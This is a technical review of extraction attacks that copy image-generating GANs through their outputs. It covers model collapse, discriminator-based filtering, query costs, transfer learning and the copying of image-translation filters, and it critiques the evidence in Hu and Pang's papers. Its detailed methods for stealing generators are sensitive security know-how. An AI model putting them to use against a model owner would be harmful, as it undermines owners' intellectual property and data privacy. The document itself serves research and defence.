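Cluster shares can also hide losses within a cluster. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained generators on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and the previous generator's output, some of it deliberately distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Other images had drifted into the category and kept its total up. Something similar could happen inside one of Hu and Pang's 30 clusters without changing its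 size.

### Training on generated data

Other researchers study the same loss of variety under the name model collapse, the decline of generators that learn from generated data over many rounds. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe common patterns becoming over-represented, rare ones fading, and the output growing less diverse, much as in the copied GANs. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) links the shrinking variety to common loss functions that pull a model towards the average. GANs don't use those loss functions, so that explanation doesn't apply directly, but they also tend to lose variety through mode collapse.

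The same paper recounts an argument that the rare parts of a dataset often belong to marginalized communities, so these communities may lose out first. If that applies to faces, a copied generator would under-represent such groups even more than its target does. Hu and Pang's clusters have no labels, so their results don't show which kinds of face became rarer.

In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), each diffusion model trained only on images generated by the previous one, and both quality and diversity fell rapidly. Adding the original photographs and earlier generated images slowed the decline. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) summarizes experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues in which, without enough fresh real data, either quality or diversity collapsed within a few rounds.

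An extraction attack is only one such round, however, and doesn't necessarily start a collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can learn entirely from generated data without collapsing if its source is stable. A target whose weights don't change is stable in this sense. The copy inherits the target's errors and adds some of its own, but the errors don't keep growing.

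They could grow if the copy's outputs were later used as training data. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, show that the stability of a group of models depends on how much generated data each one uses and on the loops through which that data circulates. A single theft creates no loop, but one would form if the owner later collected training images from the web that included the copy's outputs.

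Researchers still disagree about how serious the long-run problem is. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of generated data can induce collapse, and that the damage is generally considered irreversible. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) objects that warnings often leave out how long collapse would take. It considers a simple model that starts with N equally common outcomes. Each round draws D samples and adopts the observed frequencies as the new distribution. The expected time until only one outcome survives is D log N rounds, or about 170,000 rounds for 50,000 images and 30 equal clusters. But this model loses variety only through chance, and Hu and Pang's copies lost far more in a single round than chance explains, so the formula is a poor guide to how long a chain of copied GANs would last.

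Hu trained a chain of SNGANs, each copying the one before, for four generations to see whether an owner could still recognize the later copies. He reported the recognition scores but not the quality or variety of the images.

### How perfect was the "perfect" copy?

Hu and Pang describe the fidelity distance of 1.02 as "a perfect extraction attack". This is impressive, given that the copy learned from a quarter as many images as its target, but a perfect copy would have a distance of zero, apart from sampling error.

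The result also came from the most favourable pairing, in which the copy had the same design and recommended settings as the target. An attacker without inside knowledge could match these only by a good guess. Hu and Pang expect attackers to have a weaker model than the target more often. In their experiment, this case is an SNGAN copying a PGGAN, which gave a fidelity distance of 4.49 on faces and 6.11 on churches.

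The preprint called the overall results "acceptable", while the conference paper called the same numbers "excellent", citing StyleGAN's FID of 2.65 on bedroom photographs for comparison. That figure measures the distance between a generator and its real training images, on a different subject, so it isn't a good benchmark for the distance between a copy and its target.

Nearly all the evidence rests on FID, which can miss differences in the shape of two distributions. Some researchers instead measure precision, the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall, the share of the real variety that the generator covers. *A Markovian View* describes a diffusion model whose precision rose while its recall fell sharply after generated images entered its training data. A copied GAN could change in the same way, and FID would combine the two effects into one number. Hu and Pang did not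 report precision and recall for their copies, and they did not repeat the runs to show how much the FID scores vary by chance.

The images were also small. A face at 64 by 64 pixels shows little hair or skin texture for a copy to get wrong, whereas PGGAN's developers designed it for faces of 1,024 by 1,024. Hu and Pang also copied a StyleGAN that generates bedrooms at 256 by 256, with a fidelity distance of 4.12, but that test changed the subject and the target's design as well as the image size. PGGAN and SNGAN were three or four years old in 2021, and the results may not carry over to the much larger GANs of 2026.

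Hu and Pang controlled both sides of the attack. Their targets answered every request, up to 90,000 of them, with unaltered images. A commercial service might cap the number of requests or alter the images. It might also replace its model during the attack, and the attacker would then unknowingly train the copy on images from two different generators.

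## Using the discriminator to get closer to the training data

All the copies of the face and church generators were farther from the training data than their targets were, and extra queries narrowed the gap only slowly. Every image the attacker requests comes from p_g, so the attacker can't learn where p_g differs from p_r, even from a very large batch.

Hu and Pang illustrate this with a standard toy problem in GAN research. The training data are points on a plane, grouped in 25 small clusters. Each cluster follows a two-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a small GAN on these points and counted a generated point as good if it lay within 0.2 (four standard deviations) of the centre of its cluster.

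| Points from the generator | Share that are good | Number that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, drawn directly | 94.36% | 282 |
| 10,000, drawn directly | 94.31% | 569 |
| 50,000, drawn directly | 94.15% | 2,925 |
| 50,000, after filtering | 95.64% | 2,180 |

The number of bad samples rises with the number of queries, as Hu and Pang write, but the share of bad samples stays just under 6%, and the small differences between the first three rows could be due to chance. In the real data, only about 0.03% of points are bad. A copy trained on any of the unfiltered batches would therefore learn to put far too many points outside the clusters.

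The filter in the last row, which uses the target's discriminator, removed about a quarter of the bad points. This test doesn't measure the balance between clusters, though, so a generator that reproduced one cluster perfectly and missed the other 24 would score 99.97%.

### From a score to a ratio

The filter relies on a result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved about the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator. A single image x contributes this much to the discriminator's loss:

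−p_r(x) log D(x) − p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, which means p_r(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the optimal discriminator:

D*(x) = p_r(x) / (p_r(x) + p_g(x))

Rearranging this gives the ratio that the attacker wants:

r(x) = D*(x) / (1 − D*(x)) = p_r(x) / p_g(x)

An image with a score of 0.6 is 1.5 times as common in the training data as in the generator's output, while one with a score of 0.4 is two-thirds as common. The attacker can work out this ratio without knowing p_r or p_g.

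If GAN training reached its ideal end point, every score would be 1/2, every ratio would be 1, and the filter would change nothing. In practice, the discriminator still has information that the generator hasn't learned. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, suggest several reasons. Both networks have limited capacity, developers may stop training too early, and it may be easier to detect that a distribution is wrong than to produce the right one.

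### Choosing which images to keep

Azadi and colleagues point out that the simplest filter, which discards every image that scores below some threshold, doesn't recover p_r. An image that the generator makes too often may still belong in the training data, so the filter should make such images rarer without eliminating them.

They keep each image with probability r(x)/M, where M is the largest ratio of any image. This is exact in theory but wasteful. In one test, 98.9% of the images had less than a one in ten thousand chance of being kept. They therefore added an adjustment that accepts more images, but the result no longer matches p_r exactly, even with a perfect discriminator.

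Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoid the need for M by comparing images with each other. Their method keeps one current image, x. The generator proposes a new image, x′, which replaces the current one with probability

min(1, r(x′)/r(x))

Suppose 60% of the training photographs show people with glasses, but only 40% of the generator's images do. An optimal discriminator would score faces with glasses at 0.6 and faces without at 0.4, so the ratios are 1.5 and about 0.67. If the current face has glasses and the proposed one doesn't, the probability of switching is 0.67/1.5, or about 0.44. In the opposite case, the switch always happens.

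Consider the case where 1,000 of these chains run side by side and 600 of them currently hold a face with glasses. The generator proposes a face without glasses for 360 of those 600, and 160 of them switch. It proposes a face with glasses for 160 of the other 400, and all 160 switch. Because 160 chains switch in each direction, the share with glasses stays at 60%, as in the training data. If the chains start at the generator's share of 40%, the share rises to 53% after one step and 58% after two.

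Hu and Pang use this method to collect images for their copies:

1. Take some real training images and an equal number of generated ones, and run the discriminator on all of them.
2. Fit a logistic regression that converts the discriminator's score into the probability that an image is real. This step is called calibration.
3. Start a chain from a randomly chosen real image.
4. Request a new image from the target, calculate its ratio from the calibrated score, and accept or reject it by the rule above. Do this K times.
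5. Keep the final image if the generator made it. If the chain is still at the real image, discard it.
6. Start new chains until there are 50,000 images.

Calibration is essential here because the discriminators of PGGAN and SNGAN output unrestricted scores instead of probabilities. Calibration also helps with discriminators that output probabilities. Turner and colleagues tested DCGAN, an early design, on small photographs, using a statistic that should stay within about 3.35 of zero if the probabilities are right. During training, the statistic ranged from −78 to 49 without calibration and from −2.9 to 3.6 with it.

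Turner et al. calibrated the discriminator on images held out from training. Hu and Pang's target GANs had trained on every image in each collection, including the ones used for calibration. A discriminator that has partly memorized those images would score them too high, which could distort the density ratios computed from its scores.

### What filtering costs and what it can't fix

Hu and Pang acknowledge that filtering requires more queries, but they count only the 50,000 images that remain. Turner and colleagues often used 640 steps per chain. At that length, 50,000 separate chains would need 32 million queries. These would cost about $48,000 at the Google price that Hu and Pang used, compared with $73.50 for the unfiltered attack. Turner and colleagues found that most of the benefit came in the first 100 steps, which would still cost about $7,500. An attacker could save money by reusing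 proposals in several chains, but the images would then be less independent and include more duplicates.

A filter also can't supply samples that the generator never produces. In a one-dimensional test by Turner and colleagues, the generator had missed one of four clusters almost entirely. Their method rebuilt most of the cluster from the few points the generator produced there, but failed at the far edge, where such points were too rare. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) makes the same criticism of filters and proposes using the discriminator to modify the images instead. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that both filters also depend heavily on a near-optimal discriminator, which is hard to guarantee.

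The gains on real images have been uneven. On ImageNet, the filter of Azadi and colleagues lowered one generator's FID only slightly, from 18.21 to 17.14. Turner and colleagues compared 16 pairs of large face images from a PGGAN. In five pairs, human judges found the unfiltered face warped and the filtered one acceptable, and the reverse never happened.

### The attack with filtered images

Hu and Pang gave their attacker the target's discriminator and 10% of its training data. They first trained copies on 50,000 filtered images, then added the real images once training had stabilized. They used the same targets and copying designs as in the basic attack, which served as the baseline.

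Filtering alone clearly reduced the accuracy distance for copies of the SNGAN targets, on both faces and churches. These were the weaker targets, so they had more errors for the filter to remove. Adding the real images reduced the distance further. Hu and Pang published these results as a bar chart without exact values, so it is hard to judge how large the gain was for each pairing.

As in the basic attack, they reported the training stage with the lowest fidelity distance. But this attacker has thousands of real images and could set some aside to estimate the accuracy distance. Choosing the stage by that estimate might have given better results.

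### Adding real images without the discriminator

Hu and Pang's preprint also tests an attacker who has some of the training data but no discriminator. This attacker trains a copy on 50,000 unfiltered images, then adds the real ones and continues training. The accuracy distances for faces, in the terms used here, were:

| Target | Copy | No real images | 10% of the training data | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
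| PGGAN | PGGAN | 4.93 | 4.54 | 4.15 | 3.78 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | 9.29 | 8.16 | 7.02 | 6.59 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | 17.32 | 11.04 | not stated | 7.89 |

The remaining pairing, a PGGAN copying an SNGAN, also improved. The SNGAN copy of the SNGAN improved most, and 30% of the data cut its accuracy distance by more than half. The gains were smaller with the PGGAN target, and even 60,000 real faces didn't bring the PGGAN copy down to the target's own distance of 3.40.

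Part of the improvement comes from having more images. A tenth of CelebA is about 20,000 photographs, so Hu and Pang compared that attack with one that used 70,000 generated images and no real ones. The attack with real images scored only slightly better, with 4.54 versus 4.65 for the PGGAN copy and 8.16 versus 8.38 for the SNGAN copy.

Images generated by a strong target can be good training data. An SNGAN trained on 90,000 images from the PGGAN had an accuracy distance of 7.38, while an SNGAN trained on all 202,599 real faces had an FID of 7.60. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it suggests that an attacker with a weak design may lose little by training on a good generator's images instead of real photographs.

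### When filtering made the copy worse

Hu and Pang also compared how often different kinds of image appeared, using the same 30 clusters and Jensen-Shannon divergence as before. They did this for the PGGAN copies of PGGAN targets. In thousandths, the results were:

| Images | Attack | Copy to target | Copy to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Basic | 1.83 | 9.10 |
| Faces | Filtering | 1.42 | 8.17 |
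| Faces | Real images, no filtering | 1.53 | 8.21 |
| Faces | Filtering and real images | 1.17 | 7.53 |
| Churches | Basic | 2.32 | 19.14 |
| Churches | Filtering | 2.28 | 19.89 |
| Churches | Real images, no filtering | 1.72 | 16.95 |
| Churches | Filtering and real images | 1.61 | 18.65 |

On faces, filtering and using real images each helped, and combining them worked best. Combining them also brought the copy closer to the target. This makes sense because the basic copy had exaggerated the target's preference for common features, so correcting this moved the copy towards both the target and the training data.

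For churches, filtering alone increased the copy's distance from the training data from 19.14 to 19.89. Adding real images to the filtered ones reduced the distance to 18.65, but using real images without filtering reduced it further, to 16.95. Filtering therefore made the match worse whether or not the attacker had real images. Hu and Pang's conference paper omits the rows for real images without filtering and describes the church results as similar to those for faces.

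Chance variation between samples of 50,000 images would not explain the increase from 19.14 to 19.89, but training the same copy twice might produce a difference that large, and Hu and Pang did not repeat the runs. Their preprint also reports that the combined attack generally beat real images alone on FID. The church results are therefore weak evidence that filtering does harm, but they show that its benefit isn't reliable.

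In every row, the copy was still farther from the training data than its target. The targets' divergences were 4.14 for faces and 14.78 for churches.

### How realistic is this attacker?

An attacker will rarely get access to the discriminator, since few developers keep it and those who do have no reason to put it behind a public interface. Turner and colleagues had the discriminator of a PGGAN trained by other researchers, but they also had its generator, and someone who has the generator doesn't need to extract a copy. A thief who breaks into a developer's files may not need to either, since the two networks are probably stored together.

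The real images may matter more than the discriminator. The formula for r(x) works with any good classifier that separates training images from the target's outputs. An attacker with 20,000 real faces could train such a classifier without stealing anything from the owner's servers. Hu and Pang did not test this approach, and the classifier would probably be less precise than the original discriminator, which was trained on ten times as many photographs.

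An attacker with a tenth of the training data already has much of what accuracy extraction is meant to obtain. If the images are a random sample, they show what the collection contains and in roughly what proportions. The attacker could also train a GAN on them directly. Hu and Pang did not train one on the real images alone, so their results don't show how much such an attacker gains from access to the target. Their experiment is more useful as a warning to owners who plan to release part of a dataset, because the released images can improve a copy of the generator.

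### What an accurate copy reveals about the training data

Hu and Pang see accuracy extraction as a threat to both the privacy and the commercial value of the training data. The commercial concern makes sense because a generator that produces the right range of images could replace the dataset for some purposes. The privacy concern needs more evidence, because a low accuracy distance doesn't show that an attacker can recover anyone's picture. A copy that made new faces in the right proportions could have as low an FID as one that reproduced the training photographs. Whether an attacker can recover the pictures is also the more important question for copyright.

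Membership inference concerns individuals more directly, because it tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) studied such attacks on generators of images, medical data and location data. The attacks can be weak, and an existing one scored 0.52 on CelebA generators before *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues) improved it to 0.61. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training set, so guessing would score 0.5.

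Property inference is closer to accuracy extraction because it concerns the dataset as a whole. Zhou and colleagues trained 40 GANs on sets of celebrity faces that were 30% to 70% men. They generated 20,000 images from each GAN, used a classifier to label them by gender, and took the share of men as their estimate for the training set. On average, the estimate was within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. The attack needed neither the discriminator nor a copy of the generator.

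Making a copy may even be counterproductive for this purpose. Hu and Pang's best copy of the face generator matched the mix of faces in the training data less closely than the target did, so someone who wants to know what kinds of face the owner collected would do better to count them in the target's own images.

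## Transfer learning: copying from few images and reusing a stolen generator

In the attacks described so far, each copy started as a network with random weights. An attacker can instead start from a GAN already trained on other images and continue training it on images from the target. This is called transfer learning, and the second round of training is called fine-tuning. Transfer learning helps an attacker who has only a few of the target's images. An attacker can also fine-tune a finished copy to generate kinds of images that the target never produced.

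### Why a trained GAN is a good starting point

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Transferring GANs*, trained a GAN on a million pictures from ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on photographs of bedrooms at 64 by 64 pixels. For comparison, they trained the same design on the bedrooms alone. The FIDs against real bedrooms were:

| Bedroom photographs | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
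| 1,000 | 256.1 | 93.4 |
| 10,000 | 73.7 | 47.0 |
| 50,000 | 45.5 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 32.9 | 24.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.0 | 18.5 |

With pretraining, 10,000 photographs gave about the same result as 50,000 without it. The advantage shrank as the number of photographs grew, but persisted at a million.

Part of the reason is that images of different subjects share fine detail. Zhao, Cong and Carin (2020), in *On Leveraging Pretrained GANs for Generation with Limited Data*, showed that the layers closest to the image, in both the generator and the discriminator, remain useful for images that look quite different from those used in pretraining. Fine-tuning can then focus on what is new about the subject.

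The result depends on which of the two networks starts from trained weights. With 100,000 bedroom photographs, Wang and colleagues reached an FID of 24.35 when they reused both networks, 30.57 when they reused only the discriminator, and 32.87 when they reused neither. Reusing only the generator gave 56.16, much worse than starting from scratch.

Grigoryev, Voynov and Babenko (2022), in *When, Why, and Which Pretrained GANs Are Useful?*, offer an explanation. The generator's starting weights determine how much of the new collection is close to its first images, and the discriminator's starting weights determine which way training moves those images. With an untrained discriminator, training can move good images away from the data. They illustrated the generator's role with ten clusters of points arranged in a circle. A GAN pretrained on a wide ring around the circle later covered more of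 the clusters than one pretrained on three of them, even though the second GAN's first points were more realistic.

They found something similar in photographs of flowers from 102 classes. A GAN that started from random weights covered only a third of the classes after its discriminator had seen 200,000 images, counting repeats. One pretrained on ImageNet covered more classes at the start and reached the others faster. Across their experiments, the starting point had much more effect on variety than on the realism of single images. When Hu and Pang extracted face generators, their copies lost rare kinds of image. Pretraining the copies might reduce this loss, but Hu and Pang did not test it.

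Grigoryev and colleagues urge researchers to publish discriminators along with generators, since both networks help in transfer learning. An attacker who trains a copy of a generator also gets a discriminator, and can use both as a starting point for further training even if the target's own discriminator stays hidden.

### Copying from about a hundred images

Hu and Pang needed tens of thousands of images for a good copy, and they considered it relatively safe for an owner to release a small number. *A two-stage model extraction attack on GANs with a small collected dataset*, published in *Computers & Security* in 2024, casts doubt on that view with an attack that works from about a hundred collected images. The attack never queries the target, so a cap on queries can't stop it. It enlarges the set with GAN inversion and vector arithmetic, then relies on additional training.

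GAN inversion runs a generator backwards. Given an image x, it looks for the latent code whose output comes closest to x:

z* = argmin_z ℓ(G(z), x)

ℓ measures the difference between two images, either pixel by pixel or by comparing visual features. For the toy generator G(z) = z + 1, inverting the output 3 gives the code 2. A real generator has no such simple solution. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two main ways to find the code. One starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the difference, which is accurate but needs a lot of computation for each image. The other trains a second network, an encoder, to estimate the code in one step. This is much faster, but the reconstructed face sometimes looks like a different person. Some methods use an encoder for the first guess and then refine it.

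The step-by-step search requires the generator's weights because it traces the error back through the generator. An attacker with no access to the target must therefore invert the images in another generator, such as a public one for the same kind of subject.

Once an image has a code, the attacker can change the image by vector arithmetic, adding to the code. Suppose codes have only two numbers, and the average code is (0.6, 0.2) for smiling faces and (0.1, 0.3) for other faces. The difference, (0.5, −0.1), is a direction that roughly corresponds to smiling. Adding it to the code (−0.2, 0.4) gives (0.3, 0.3), which should produce the same person smiling. Xia and colleagues give age as another example of such a direction. With 100 codes and ten directions, each used forwards and backwards, an attacker would have 2,000 new images.

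The new images add variety but contain little new information about the target. A smile added this way comes from the public generator and may differ from the smiles the target produces. The attacker also still has only a hundred images for estimating how often the target produces each kind of image. If 10% of the target's faces have hats, the share in a random sample of 100 will typically be off by about three percentage points, compared with 0.13 points in a sample of 50,000. A feature that occurs in 1% of the target's images has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample of 100 at all. Images that an owner has picked for a gallery would give even worse estimates, since they are unlikely to be a random sample.

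Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how poorly a small sample can represent a large collection. Measured by FID, 1,000 real bedroom photographs were farther from the full collection than the images of a GAN trained on 100,000. Part of that distance is sampling error, which raises every FID computed from few images and also makes it hard for the attacker to check a copy. FID needs the covariance of 2,048 features, but a hundred images can differ from one another in at most 99 independent directions. The attacker therefore can't reliably estimate the fidelity distance, but can look at the copy's images and judge whether they resemble the target's.

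Much of the quality of a copy made this way probably comes from the pretrained generator and the photographs it was trained on. Comparing the copy with the same pretrained generator fine-tuned on a hundred real photographs of the subject would show how much the attacker gained from the target.

### Turning a copied bedroom generator into something else

An attacker who copies a bedroom generator can generate bedroom images, but may want images of something else. Hu and Pang tested whether such a copy could also help make better generators of kitchens and classrooms.

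The target was a StyleGAN trained on about three million bedroom photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, with an FID of 2.65. It used the weights that StyleGAN's developers had released, but the attacker had access only to the generator's outputs. The attacker followed the basic black-box procedure and trained a PGGAN on 50,000 images generated by the target. The copy had a fidelity distance of 4.12 and an accuracy distance of 6.97. The accuracy distance is only 3% above the sum of the target's FID and the fidelity distance, so the copy's new errors seem to have been almost unrelated to the target's.

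The attacker then fine-tuned the copy on real photographs of other rooms. Hu and Pang considered the attack successful if the fine-tuned copy was better than a PGGAN trained from scratch on the same photographs.

| Subject | Photographs | From scratch (FID) | Starting from the copy (FID) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | 50,000 | 8.83 | 7.59 | 14% |
| Classrooms | 168,103 | 20.34 | 16.47 | 19% |

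The attack succeeded on both subjects, and the fine-tuned copy was ahead throughout the part of training that Hu and Pang plotted. The classroom result is unlikely to be due to chance. When Hu and Pang trained from scratch, they got almost exactly the FID of 20.36 that PGGAN's developers had reported for classrooms, so separate runs seem to vary by far less than the four points gained.

The fidelity and accuracy distances don't measure this kind of benefit. Both compare a copy's bedrooms with other bedrooms, while the fine-tuned model has to match photographs of kitchens or classrooms. Fine-tuning moves the model away from both the target and the target's training data. (It may also make it harder for the owner to prove that the model began as a copy.)

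### Did the attacker need to steal anything?

Hu and Pang conclude from this experiment that extraction "severely violates intellectual property of the model owners". But they compared starting from the copied generator only with starting from random weights, and Wang and colleagues had already shown that pretraining helps. To show that the theft itself was useful, Hu and Pang would have needed a third PGGAN, pretrained on 50,000 real bedroom photographs. An attacker could download those photographs from LSUN, the public collection that also supplied the kitchens and classrooms, without copying anyone's model.

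The nearest thing to this comparison is in *Transferring GANs*. Wang and colleagues pretrained GANs on four collections of real images and fine-tuned each one on 50,000 kitchens:

| Pretrained on | Images used for pretraining | FID on kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 42.43 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 200,000 | 38.41 |
| Places (many kinds of scene) | 2.4 million | 34.59 |
| ImageNet (many kinds of object) | 1 million | 34.35 |
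| LSUN bedrooms | 3 million | 28.54 |

Pretraining on real bedrooms cut the kitchen generator's FID by a third, and even pretraining on celebrity faces cut it by 9%. The scores aren't comparable with Hu and Pang's, because Wang and colleagues used an older design and smaller images. They also pretrained on all three million bedrooms, so their result doesn't show what 50,000 would achieve. Still, if faces can improve a kitchen generator, a 14% improvement from copied bedrooms is weak evidence that the copying was necessary.

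Either starting point could do better in the missing comparison. Generated images are easier to learn from than real ones, as the SNGAN copies of PGGAN suggested, so a PGGAN pretrained on StyleGAN's bedrooms might be the better one. But 50,000 real photographs contain rare kinds of bedroom that the target generates too seldom. If Grigoryev and colleagues are right that variety matters most in a starting point, the real photographs should have the advantage.

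The copy also had more training, because it had trained on bedrooms before kitchens, while the comparison network started from scratch. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training from scratch for a long time closed much of the gap, so some of Hu and Pang's improvement may reflect the additional training.

Researchers disagree about which generator is the best starting point for transfer learning. Wang and colleagues concluded that training on many images of one subject is better than training on fewer images of many subjects, which would favour using a copied bedroom generator to make images of other rooms. Grigoryev and colleagues found the opposite with the later StyleGAN2. Their ImageNet generator made poor images, with an FID of 49.8, but starting from it beat training from scratch on every collection they tried, and it was usually among the best starting points. They attribute the disagreement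 to the weaker GANs of 2018. Hu and Pang's PGGAN used the same loss function as those GANs, so the older advice may apply better to their experiment. For an attacker with a newer design, a free ImageNet generator could be as useful as a stolen one, and Grigoryev and colleagues have published theirs.

An attacker can also estimate whether a generator is worth copying for this purpose. Grigoryev and colleagues compared images from each candidate generator with the new collection, and checked whether various measures identified the best starting point. FID failed on three collections, as did recall, which measures variety. Precision, which measures realism, failed on seven. The realism of a target's images is therefore a poor predictor of its value as a starting point.

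Theft would matter more if the target had been trained on private images unlike anything in public collections, such as a hospital's scans, because a copy could then transfer knowledge that the attacker couldn't get by downloading photographs. Hu and Pang used images of bedrooms, kitchens and classrooms, all from one public source, so their experiments don't test that case.

### Open models trained on commercial images

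Developers of open image models use commercial generators in much the same way. They send prompts to a proprietary model, collect its images, and use them to train another model. Wu and colleagues call this "a rapidly dominant paradigm" in building training data for image generation and editing. One such dataset from 2024, HQ-Edit, contains images by OpenAI's DALL-E 3. GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M contains edits by a later OpenAI model, gpt-image-1, and Pico-Banana-400K comes from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image.

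Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, published a dataset of this kind and a model trained on it. The dataset contains 91,000 images from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 45,000 generated from written descriptions and 46,000 made by editing existing images. Another commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated the descriptions and editing instructions. They then fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B, an open model, on this dataset to produce Janus-4o, which took six hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

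These models are not GANs. Janus-4o has no discriminator. It turns an image into a sequence of tokens, small units from a fixed list, and learns to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. As in Hu and Pang's attack, a new model learns from the outputs of one whose weights are private. The number of images is also similar, 91,000 for Janus-4o and 50,000 for Hu and Pang, but Janus-Pro could already generate images from text before it was trained on any of GPT-4o's.

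The fine-tuning improved that ability moderately. On GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, the overall score rose from 0.76 to 0.80. Most of the gain came from giving each object its own requested colour (0.58 to 0.70) and drawing two objects together (0.85 to 0.92). On DPG-Bench, which uses long and detailed prompts, the score rose from 84.12 to 85.71. On 52 prompts, a single evaluator preferred Janus-4o's image 52% of the time and Janus-Pro's 21%, and rated the rest as ties.

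Editing was a larger change, since Janus-Pro couldn't edit images. Janus-4o scored 3.26 on ImgEdit-Bench, slightly above the 3.17 of two open models trained on at least a million examples each. However, Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune Janus-Pro on a similar number of images from another source, so their results have the same gap as Hu and Pang's. Wu and colleagues describe many datasets that developers have built with open image models and editing tools, so such a comparison would be feasible.

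Janus-4o's training rewards fidelity, because the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce GPT-4o's image for a given prompt. But Chen and colleagues wanted a more capable model, and their tests measure whether its images follow the instructions. That ability is closest to the accuracy that a thief wants from a copied classifier, or to what Mi and colleagues call functionality. Accuracy in the sense used for GANs would instead mean closeness to GPT-4o's training data, which outsiders can't measure.

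The way developers clean these datasets also favours usefulness over fidelity. If a commercial model is asked to make a car red and also repaints the house behind it, a faithful copy should learn to make the same mistake. GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M instead used GPT-4o to rewrite each instruction to describe what actually changed, so the new instruction would mention both the car and the house. The image still comes from the commercial model, but a model trained on the corrected pair learns to follow instructions better than the commercial model did. To measure fidelity, a developer would have to give the copy and the commercial model the same original instructions and compare their images one by one.

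## Copying GANs that turn one image into another

Many photo apps offer image-translation GANs as filters, for example to turn a selfie into an anime character. An attacker can submit images to a filter and collect matched pairs, each consisting of an image and the GAN's translation of it. Developers often have to train these GANs without matched pairs, so the attacker's training data can be easier to learn from than the developer's.

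### Training with and without pairs

In paired training, the developer has the desired output for every input. This is easy for super-resolution, because anyone can shrink a large photograph to make the input. Pix2Pix is a common design for paired training. Its discriminator receives the input and the output together, so it can reject a realistic picture that doesn't match the input. The generator also has to stay close to the desired output y:

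L_G = L_adversarial + λ E‖y − G(x)‖₁

The second term adds up the absolute differences between pixels, and λ sets how much they count.

For a Monet filter, no such pairs exist, since nobody has photographs of the exact scenes that Monet painted. CycleGAN, a design for unpaired training, needs only a pile of photographs and a separate pile of paintings. It trains two generators, G from photographs to paintings and F from paintings to photographs, each with its own discriminator. The discriminators push the outputs to look like real paintings and real photographs, but they don't check that a painting shows the same scene as the photograph it came from. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which is low when an image that goes through both generators comes back unchanged:

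L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

This can still produce the wrong mapping. Suppose the photographs are numbers that follow N(0,1) and the paintings are numbers that follow N(1,1). As in the earlier example, x + 1 and 1 − x both produce the right distribution. Both can also be reversed exactly, with F(y) = y − 1 for the first and F(y) = 1 − y for the second, so each loss is the same for both functions. A single matched pair can show which is right. If the input 1 belongs with the output 2, then G(x) = x + 1 is correct.

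An attacker can get such pairs by querying a CycleGAN, then train a copy with the simpler paired method, without needing any paintings. However, the pairs show how the target renders a photograph, which may differ from how Monet would have painted the scene.

### Monet paintings, anime faces and sharper photographs

Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021), in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*, carried out the first extraction attack on image-translation GANs. Their attacker knows what the target is for, but not its design or its training data. They attacked three targets:

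| Task | Target | Target's training data | Copy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to Monet painting | CycleGAN | 6,287 photographs, and paintings from a set of 1,193 | Pix2Pix | 14,034 |
| Selfie to anime face | UGATIT | 3,400 selfies and 3,400 anime faces | Pix2Pix | 162,770 |
| Super-resolution (four times larger) | SRGAN | 800 matched pairs | SRResNet | 2,650 |

UGATIT resembles CycleGAN but adds a module that picks out the most important parts of the image. SRResNet is similar to the generator in SRGAN. The anime target reproduces the model behind Selfie2Anime, a public website whose developers had disclosed the model's design and data. Szyller and colleagues trained their own version because of the website's terms on reverse engineering and scraping.

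They tested the two style filters on images from the target's own dataset and on a larger outside collection, and measured three FIDs:

| Style | Test images | Target to real examples | Copy to real examples | Copy to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 751 from the target's dataset | 58.05 | 61.62 | 42.86 |
| Monet | 4,319 landscapes | 49.59 | 53.99 | 15.38 |
| Anime | 100 from the target's dataset | 69.02 | 108.68 | 106.63 |
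| Anime | 13,233 faces | 56.06 | 69.42 | 19.67 |

On the landscapes, the copy's images were only 9% farther from real Monet paintings than the target's images were, although the copy had never trained on a real Monet. Neither model's images were very close to the paintings. Part of that distance must come from the subjects, because Monet painted different scenes from those in the test photographs, and part from having so few paintings to compare with.

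### Why 100 images can mislead

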